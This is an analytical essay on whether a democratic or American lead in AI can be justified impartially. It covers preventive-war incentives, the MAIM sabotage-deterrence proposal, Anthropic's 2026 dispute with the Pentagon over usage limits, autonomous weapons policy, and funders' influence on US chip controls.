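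Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 points. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 points by fighting it, so fighting is worth 40 points to each. Next year one of them will have AI that lets it take everything. That state could promise the other a permanent 45 points and keep 55, which would leave both better off than fighting. But once it has the AI, nothing will make it keep the promise. The other state expects to end up with nothing if it waits, so it does better to fight now.

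The danger depends on how decisive the weaker state expects the advantage to be. If it thinks it has a chance *p* of losing everything and otherwise expects to keep 50 points, waiting is worth 50(1 − *p*), which exceeds 40 only when *p* is below 20 per cent. A lead that plainly couldn't disarm or conquer the other side would therefore be much less provocative than one that might.

Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence create a problem for his own strategy. If AI could find an enemy's submarines and blind its satellites, China and Russia would have the same reason to fear American AI as the United States has to fear theirs. A coalition that sought those abilities would give two nuclear powers reason to think they might soon lose their last protection. The coalition could instead avoid threatening their nuclear forces and let them verify some of that restraint, though software is harder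 to inspect than missiles and submarines.

Preventive attacks on nuclear powers appear to be rare. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States during the American nuclear monopoly, and American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of those targets had nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation makes war far more destructive. In the example, if each state lost 40 points from war instead of 10, fighting would be worth only 10 points, and the weaker state should wait unless it put the chance of losing everything above 80 per cent.

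However, an attack on a data centre might not start a full war. A government that would never launch missiles to prevent a rival's breakthrough might be willing to corrupt the rival's computers.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a theory of deterrence on that possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state that aggressively bids to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

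The rivals would first spy on a project. If it alarmed them, they could secretly degrade its training runs, then openly attack its computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already close to this situation. They want governments to stabilise it by agreeing on what would trigger each response, keeping large data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would not let the United States build one unopposed.

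An impartial person could find deterrence through sabotage attractive. If it worked, no country could gain enough power to control everyone else, and the people of Zambia or Brazil wouldn't be ruled by a foreign power they hadn't chosen. It would also stop a coalition from gaining overwhelming superiority, because rivals would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as nuclear deterrence does. Nuclear powers can usually detect incoming missiles, but AI improves by degrees, and a data centre designing a decisive weapon may look much like one writing commercial software. A government might strike too early because of a false alarm, or fail to act in time. Sabotage may also achieve little, since developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere and recover more easily than a city could after a nuclear strike. A state that expects sabotage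 has a reason to hide and scatter its computers, which makes inspection harder.

Beijing also faces a dilemma about how severe a threat to make. The threat of a small cyberattack is believable, but the attack may cause only a brief delay. Bombing a data centre in Virginia might end the project, but it would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, so Washington might not believe the threat. If Beijing carried it out, the war that followed could kill far more people than the attack was meant to protect.

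MAIM also has to be justified under just war theory. Sabotaging a project that has harmed nobody is preventive, so it lacks a just cause in the traditional sense, although corrupting a training run without hurting anyone is much easier to defend than killing engineers. The theory seems useful as a description of what frightened governments might do, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement because the deterrence depends on each side correctly judging how close the other is to a breakthrough.

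### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Whether a democracy's superior weapons endanger outsiders depends partly on the limits the democracy accepts on using them. Anthropic spent most of 2026 in a dispute with the American government about such limits.

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration calls the Department of War, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to agree to similar wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply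 Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

Amodei refused on February 26. Amodei (2026) began *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He said the military already used Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis and simulation. He also reported that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and force the company to drop its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He thought it contradictory to call the company a security risk while treating its model as essential to security.

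Hegseth formally applied the label on March 3, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the action legally unsound and said the company had no choice but to challenge it in court. He also told customers that the label applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

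Because the government had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco held that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the military considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

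On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it for Pentagon work.

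The government has a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a private company, should decide how a country defends itself. But foreigners elect neither the president nor Anthropic's directors. A contract that barred autonomous warfare protected them, though they had done nothing to obtain that protection and could not defend it. Allowing "any lawful use" instead would also affect surveillance of foreigners more than surveillance of Americans, because American law restricts spying on Americans far more tightly than spying on foreigners abroad.

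### The same weapon at home and abroad

Anthropic's contract barred mass surveillance of Americans but included no equivalent protection for anyone else. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare was not limited by nationality. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, however, Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, only within the United States, including in police work. He sees no justification for using them against Americans, but he sees "a legitimate case" for using them against foreign adversaries, such as Russia in its invasion of Ukraine.

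These positions are compatible if the contract's ban was meant to last only until the weapons had proper safeguards. In January Amodei had urged great caution about autonomous weapons but had not ruled them out. If the ban was temporary, foreigners would be protected only for now, while Americans would be protected permanently.

*The Adolescence of Technology* could suggest an even sharper division. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* concludes that Amodei considers the same tools legitimate when democracies use them against autocracies. That fits his view of autonomous weapons but goes too far about surveillance and propaganda. His proposed international taboo would cover some large-scale uses of both, along with some offensive uses of autonomous weapons. He also wants these weapons to obey court orders, legislation and senior human overseers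 wherever they operate, perhaps with judges or a legal panel holding an off switch. His proposals would therefore give foreigners some protection, although only Americans would control the switch in the American version.

A defender of the division could appeal to constitutional authority. A government has police, courts and prisons at home, so it can arrest a dangerous person there instead of sending a drone, but it can't arrest an invading army. This is the necessity test again, and it is impartial, because the same rule would protect a Russian tourist in Chicago and permit an attack on an American who had joined Russia's invasion. But it supports a distinction between policing and war, not between Americans and foreigners, since a farmer living near the front in Ukraine or Russia is no more an invader than the tourist is.

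A government's authority over its own citizens also helps explain why surveillance rules protect them more than foreigners. A government that reads its citizens' messages can jail them, take their children or ruin their businesses. The American government usually has less power over a teacher in Nairobi than the Kenyan government does, so she has less to fear from its spies. But military superiority is meant to increase that power. If the United States could pressure her government or strike anyone on earth with a drone, American surveillance would become almost as dangerous to her as Kenyan surveillance.

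The other impartial reason is **the danger of a coup**. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that they would leave too few "fingers on the button". If an American president used a drone army to abolish elections, people in every country would suffer because an autocrat would control the most powerful AI. A foreigner can therefore support a domestic ban for her own sake.

The same fear of a coup gives little reason to allow unrestricted use of these weapons abroad. Drones that a government built to fight in Asia could fly over Ohio if the people controlling them gave the order, even if domestic use were banned. Preventing a coup depends more on who can command the weapons, how many people must agree and who can switch them off than on such a ban. These safeguards have to cover the whole arsenal, including weapons stationed overseas.

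Human refusal protects foreigners as well. In 1968, while American soldiers were killing hundreds of civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. An army of obedient drones would have nobody like Thompson, but it might not commit such a massacre in the first place if its designers made the weapons follow the laws of war more strictly than frightened or angry soldiers do. The design of these weapons matters just as much to foreign civilians as to citizens of the country that builds them.

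The remaining justification is **unequal moral weight**, the view that wrongly killing or spying on a foreigner matters less. It is the only one of these reasons that conflicts directly with impartiality. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin took a position of this kind in 2005, arguing that a state should usually put its own soldiers' safety ahead of that of foreign civilians outside its control. Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied that soldiers should take the same care with foreign civilians as they would with fellow citizens. As Goodin points out, even people who accept special duties to compatriots usually think that states have strict duties not to harm foreigners, so many of them should side with Walzer and Margalit.

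Amodei does not claim that foreigners matter less, and he can explain much of his division by necessity and the fear of a coup. His rule depends on the military situation if he would accept the same error rate from an autonomous weapon in a Ukrainian or Russian town as in an American town it was defending from invaders, but on nationality if he would demand a safer weapon for the American town.

An impartial rule could still allow some autonomous weapons. A system that shoots down missiles over the open sea puts few civilians at risk, and a human may be too slow to operate it. The rule would require much stronger safeguards for weapons that hunt people in towns, and the same standard of accuracy in every country. Members of a democratic coalition that shared AI-powered drones could also share control of the off switch. Surveillance policy already has a modest precedent for protecting foreigners.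 In 2014 President Obama ordered American intelligence agencies to respect people's privacy interests regardless of nationality, and in 2022 President Biden created a court-like body to review complaints from people in approved countries, including those of the European Union. Both steps left the agencies with wide powers to spy abroad.

### Human control in Washington and Beijing

A limit on military AI that both great powers accepted would protect Chinese and American civilians on the same terms. But when Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke to CNBC the day after the Shenzhen agreement, he described its limit in several ways that differ a good deal in scope. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not act autonomously in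 "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. A drone may not choose its own targets if humans must take part in every decision, but if they need only launch major operations, a general could approve an invasion and leave the rest to drones.

In the official Chinese account, published by Xinhua, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention military decisions. Both governments therefore endorse human control in general, but only the American side has described a military commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

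The United States and China reached a clearer understanding in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). That promise covers a single, identifiable decision. Conventional war involves thousands of decisions, many made in seconds, so a promise of human involvement could mean anything from approving each target to approving a campaign. Both countries also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at an international summit in A Coruña, Spain, as reported in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

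Even the narrower commitment could be worth having, because if a faulty system mistook an exercise for an attack, a human might stop it before it started a war. But it would not solve the commitment problem, because a human can order a preventive attack as readily as a machine can, and Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. It also would not protect foreign civilians equally, since requiring a human to approve a strike doesn't limit how many of them the strike may kill. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the commitment in writing and define which military actions count as "major".

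## Can people judge their own side's advantage impartially?

Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner all live in the country they think should lead in AI, and all three have a business interest in its lead. Amodei and Altman run AI companies. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, the fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

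Someone with no such investments could also reach their conclusion for bad reasons. A Westerner who sincerely counts everyone equally has probably grown up with elections and a free press, and may find it hard to imagine a good life without them. Her salary may come from an AI company or from a donor who owns part of one. If she wants to influence policy, officials in Washington will listen more readily when she talks about beating China. Critics say something like this happened to effective altruism.

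### The think tank and the White House

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been the movement's largest funder. Most of the foundation's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had worked in global health, studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and run the research agency of the American intelligence services.

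In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which explains its first grant to the center, Open Philanthropy argued that national security officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority". The foundation did not say it wanted America to stay ahead, and it feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more dangerous.

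CSET itself argued for a democratic lead from the start. In a letter to the Commerce Department on January 10, 2019, CSET (2019) warned of "substantial risks to national and global security" if democracies lost their lead in AI. In April 2020 Khan and Flynn, two of its researchers, argued for keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips by denying it the machines that make them. In *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*, his testimony to Congress that September, Matheny (2020) recommended export controls on those machines, enforced jointly by the United States and its allies. He spent more of his testimony on attracting foreign scientists and funding research, and warned that "imitating China is not a winning strategy".

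CSET's reasons were partly impartial. Its *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* argues for instrumental partiality, on the grounds that if democracies control the production of advanced chips, they can ensure that the technology is safe and ethical enough "to broadly benefit the world". Khan and Flynn also appealed to a narrower reason, the security interests of democratic states.

Several people then moved from CSET into government. Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that he brought in Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague, to help with AI policy (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Tarun Chhabra, who had also worked at CSET, became a White House technology adviser and later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. The government announced its first big chip controls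 in October 2022.

Matheny left to run RAND, and Amodei found the entente strategy in a draft RAND paper. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million to spend as Matheny saw fit. Part of it went to a new centre for China studies, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

### Did effective altruists stoke the rivalry?

*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in February 2024, accuses effective altruist think tanks of using their access to the White House to push a hawkish agenda. It says the October 2022 export controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

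The documents support part of this. CSET's researchers recommended controls on chip technology years before the government adopted them, and some of them later held jobs where they could influence the decision. But Matheny had left the White House four months before the controls came out, and officials who had never heard of effective altruism had their own reasons to want controls. Donors often support people who already agree with them, and the Washington Examiner, which is unsympathetic to the people it describes, acknowledges that ties to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views.

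Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also said he had worked his entire career to ensure that "the United States — not China — leads the world in AI". This is an ordinary aim for an American official, but his statement doesn't mention anyone else's welfare.

Effective altruists remember this period differently from one another. Some recall that CSET set out to calm exaggerated fears of Chinese AI, because they thought such fears made an arms race more likely. Others recall that beating China was the main reason people gave for the chip controls. Some people took an intermediate position and liked the controls because they slowed China without speeding up American AI.

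CSET's publications support the claim that it tried to deflate fears. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated with low to moderate confidence that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. They were more confident that it was not spending the tens of billions a year that some people had suggested. MIT Technology Review wrote that the numbers "directly oppose the prevailing narrative", and that the United States might be outspending China on military AI. In 2023 CSET's Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that fears of regulation letting China overtake America were overblown, according to CSET's summary of her article.

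CSET did not always play China down. According to the South China Morning Post, a later CSET study of more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts found that China's armed forces might be spending as much on AI as America's, or more.

Both sets of memories can be accurate, because someone can believe that China is behind and want to keep it there. Khan and Flynn's proposed controls on chipmaking machines depended on China's inability to make the machines itself. So evidence that CSET countered fears of Chinese strength doesn't show that it opposed American dominance.

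The movement's critics on the right make nearly the opposite charge. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that RAND had played an outsized role in drafting Biden's executive order on AI, which he thought would discourage American innovation. The two charges can be partly reconciled, because someone who fears losing control of AI may want to slow both China, with chip controls, and American companies, with safety rules.

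A movement founded on equal concern for everyone funded an institution whose staff argued for one bloc's advantage, and some of those staff later helped govern the leading country. Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy's money led to the chip controls, and each step may have been reasonable. But the foundation had warned about officials who cared too much about superiority, and it would be useful to know how it judges the results by that standard.

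### A premise that suits everyone's business

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, puts more of the responsibility on companies. It reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors if their work on technologies such as facial recognition was restricted.

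Companies have since drawn remarkably different conclusions from the premise that America must beat China:

- In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, and used the rivalry to argue for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.
- The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".
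- Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and Anthropic that it wins by keeping the best chips from China.

Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Amodei saying that selling chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, disagreed at the same event. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad.

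At least one side of the dispute over chips must be wrong, yet each company takes the position its business would predict. A company's position therefore tells an outsider little about which side is right. The premise that leadership in AI is a matter of national security is also useful because it is so hard to oppose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that it creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

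The critics have interests and connections too. Transformer's article discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also paid for CSET. The article is largely based on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote for the view that Americans constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The two accounts are therefore not independent. Jacobin opposes American power in general, so it would probably have criticised the chip controls whatever their effects.

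### How close Anthropic is to the movement

Anthropic's leaders describe only modest ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei has written that he donated to GiveWell in its early days. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated.

The personal and financial ties are still considerable. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that one of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whom he later married, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. The Washington Examiner reports that in 2025 he transferred his stake, then worth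 about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer gains personally, but his charity will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

These ties help explain why effective altruists and Anthropic often use the same arguments, but they don't show who influenced whom. They also don't prove that anyone is insincere, since a person who believed that careful companies should lead would naturally join one, invest in one or marry someone who agreed.

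### What psychologists have found about taking sides

In experiments published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed how little it takes to create a side. They told schoolboys in Bristol that their groups were based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but actually assigned them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between anonymous members of the two groups. Many boys accepted less money for their own group if this put it further ahead of the other. An impartial person can want her side to lead in AI only for what the lead makes possible, so she should be suspicious if she enjoys being ahead for its own sake.

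Stuart Oskamp found in 1965 that American students judged the same kinds of action more favourably when the United States took them than when the Soviet Union did. In a later experiment by Constance Stillinger and colleagues, Americans considered a proposal for deep cuts in both countries' nuclear weapons. Of those told it came from President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 44 per cent of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a rival is likely to propose terms that suit him. But if Americans react the same way to proposals from Beijing, they may reject an agreement on AI that they would have accepted from Washington.

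Careful argument only partly protects against bias toward one's own side. In a 1990 review of research on motivated reasoning, the psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded that people usually can't believe something just because they want to. They first have to build a case that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer, and they do it by choosing which memories and evidence to consult. An essay full of good evidence could therefore be the result of a selective search.

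None of these experiments studied effective altruists, who may well be less biased than most people, since many of them give large sums to strangers in poor countries. But Gert's analysis of impartiality implies that someone can be impartial in one respect and not in another. The strangers they help are not their rivals, so this giving does not show that they would be impartial toward rivals.

Careless language, such as describing a country as a single agent, makes bias easier. A newsletter might say that China has protected its access to chips by smuggling them, buying chip models just below the legal limit and investing in its own factories. Smugglers, private companies and the government did those things for different reasons, but the sentence suggests that one agent planned them all. "America is ahead" similarly describes several companies as if they were one national team. Amadori and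 colleagues quote the argument that the existing race to AGI is mainly between companies headquartered in the United States.

Naming countries is sometimes correct. Governments impose export controls, and Taiwan's government provided much of the money that started TSMC. Companies also pay taxes in their home countries and have to obey the laws there. The way to be accurate is to say who did what, and to use "China" for the government only when the government acted.

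### Tests for a supporter of a lead

A good way to check an argument is to imagine presenting it to an informed person from neither bloc, such as a doctor in Indonesia. An AI catastrophe would kill her along with everyone else, so she has reason to listen to Amodei's argument that a lead allows time for safety. She may also accept that an autocracy with powerful AI would be dangerous. She would find it harder to believe that the leaders would share the benefits, especially after the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users. Because the country isn't hers, the appeal to "mortgaging our future as a country" gives her no reason to agree.

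Not all allies are persuaded. An anthology from the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge argues against treating AI as a zero-sum race, and its contributors include the military historian Lawrence Freedman and Japan's former foreign minister Taro Kono. They come from the democratic bloc, so we can't infer the Indonesian doctor's view from theirs. Her view wouldn't settle the question either, because Indonesia may get better terms while two powers compete for its business, which gives her a reason to dislike any decisive lead.

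A harder test is to swap the countries in the argument. A utilitarian in Shanghai might argue that China should be two years ahead in AI, because it would then have time to test its systems and because American companies are too reckless to trust. An American who accepts this safety argument only when the United States is ahead is relying on something other than safety, presumably the difference between the two governments.

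A real difference between the sides can justify rejecting the mirror-image argument. In 1943 a German could have copied every Allied argument for victory, changing only the names, and would still have been wrong. The claimed difference must rest on evidence that an impartial Chinese reader could check. "We have better values" does not meet that test, but a claim based on the record of mass killing by different kinds of government does. The claim that American laboratories are safer can also meet it, as long as someone applies the same measure to both countries.

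Supporters should also be able to name conditions under which their own country should not lead. Amodei partly meets this test. He told ChinaTalk that his view would be completely different if China had liberalised, and he says democracies must not use AI to repress their own people. MacAskill does better, because he opposes the dominance of any single country and has become more doubtful about his own plan for a joint project. Aschenbrenner says "the United States must win" without naming an exception, though he admits the winner would be tempted to abuse its power.

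Most of these conditions are too vague to be much use in practice. Amodei's would be a better test if he specified what would violate it and whom he would support instead. One violation might be a president using AI to spy on opponents after a court had forbidden it. It's much easier to set such a limit before one's own government has reached it.

The best evidence of impartiality is a willingness to make sacrifices for safeguards that protect outsiders, because it is easy to claim to be impartial. Anthropic made a serious sacrifice when it refused to drop its limits on military use. Its limit on autonomous weapons meets this standard because it protected foreigners too, but its limit on mass surveillance does not, because it protected only Americans.

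Anthropic's ban on customers with Chinese majority owners cost it business, which is evidence that it means what it says about China. But a patriot would make the same sacrifice. To show concern for outsiders, a company has to give something up for their benefit. Anthropic could, for example, offer a cancer laboratory in Chengdu supervised access to its models, or refuse to help with mass surveillance in any country.

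Critics of a democratic lead in AI should take these tests too. Someone who opposes American dominance should be able to say what evidence would make a democratic lead acceptable, and whether she would object as strongly to a Chinese one. An effective altruist who is proud of being above patriotism may also try to prove it by judging her own country too harshly.

### Discounting an argument without dismissing it

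A drug company has an obvious motive to say that its drug works, but if a sound trial shows that it does, the motive doesn't change the result. Likewise, we can't settle whether Amodei is right about a democratic lead by finding out why he believes in it. Bias matters when we can't check people's reasons ourselves and have to rely on their judgement.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a democratic lead in AI would be best for everyone. Suppose also that 90 per cent of Western experts would endorse the lead if it were best, and that 20 per cent of unbiased experts would endorse it by mistake if it were not. Hearing one expert endorse the lead should then raise the reader's confidence to 82 per cent (0.9 / 1.1). If bias would lead 70 per cent of the experts to endorse the lead even if it were not best, the same endorsement should raise her confidence only to 56 per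 cent (0.9 / 1.6).

Because of bias, a Western expert's endorsement of a Western lead in AI is almost no evidence in favor of that lead, though it isn't evidence against it either. A second endorsement adds even less if the two experts have shared employers, funders and drafts, as many people in this debate have. Examining the experts' premises is far more useful than counting how many Westerners agree.

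Some of those premises are easier to check than others. Researchers can count Huawei's chips, and companies with opposite interests will correct one another's figures. Nobody can measure how good the world would be under Chinese leadership, so a person's loyalties can affect that judgement more. Yet in the earlier illustrative calculation, the extra risk of catastrophe worth accepting for a democratic lead depended heavily on it. An American who isn't sure how much worse a Chinese lead would be could ask people in Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo before deciding.
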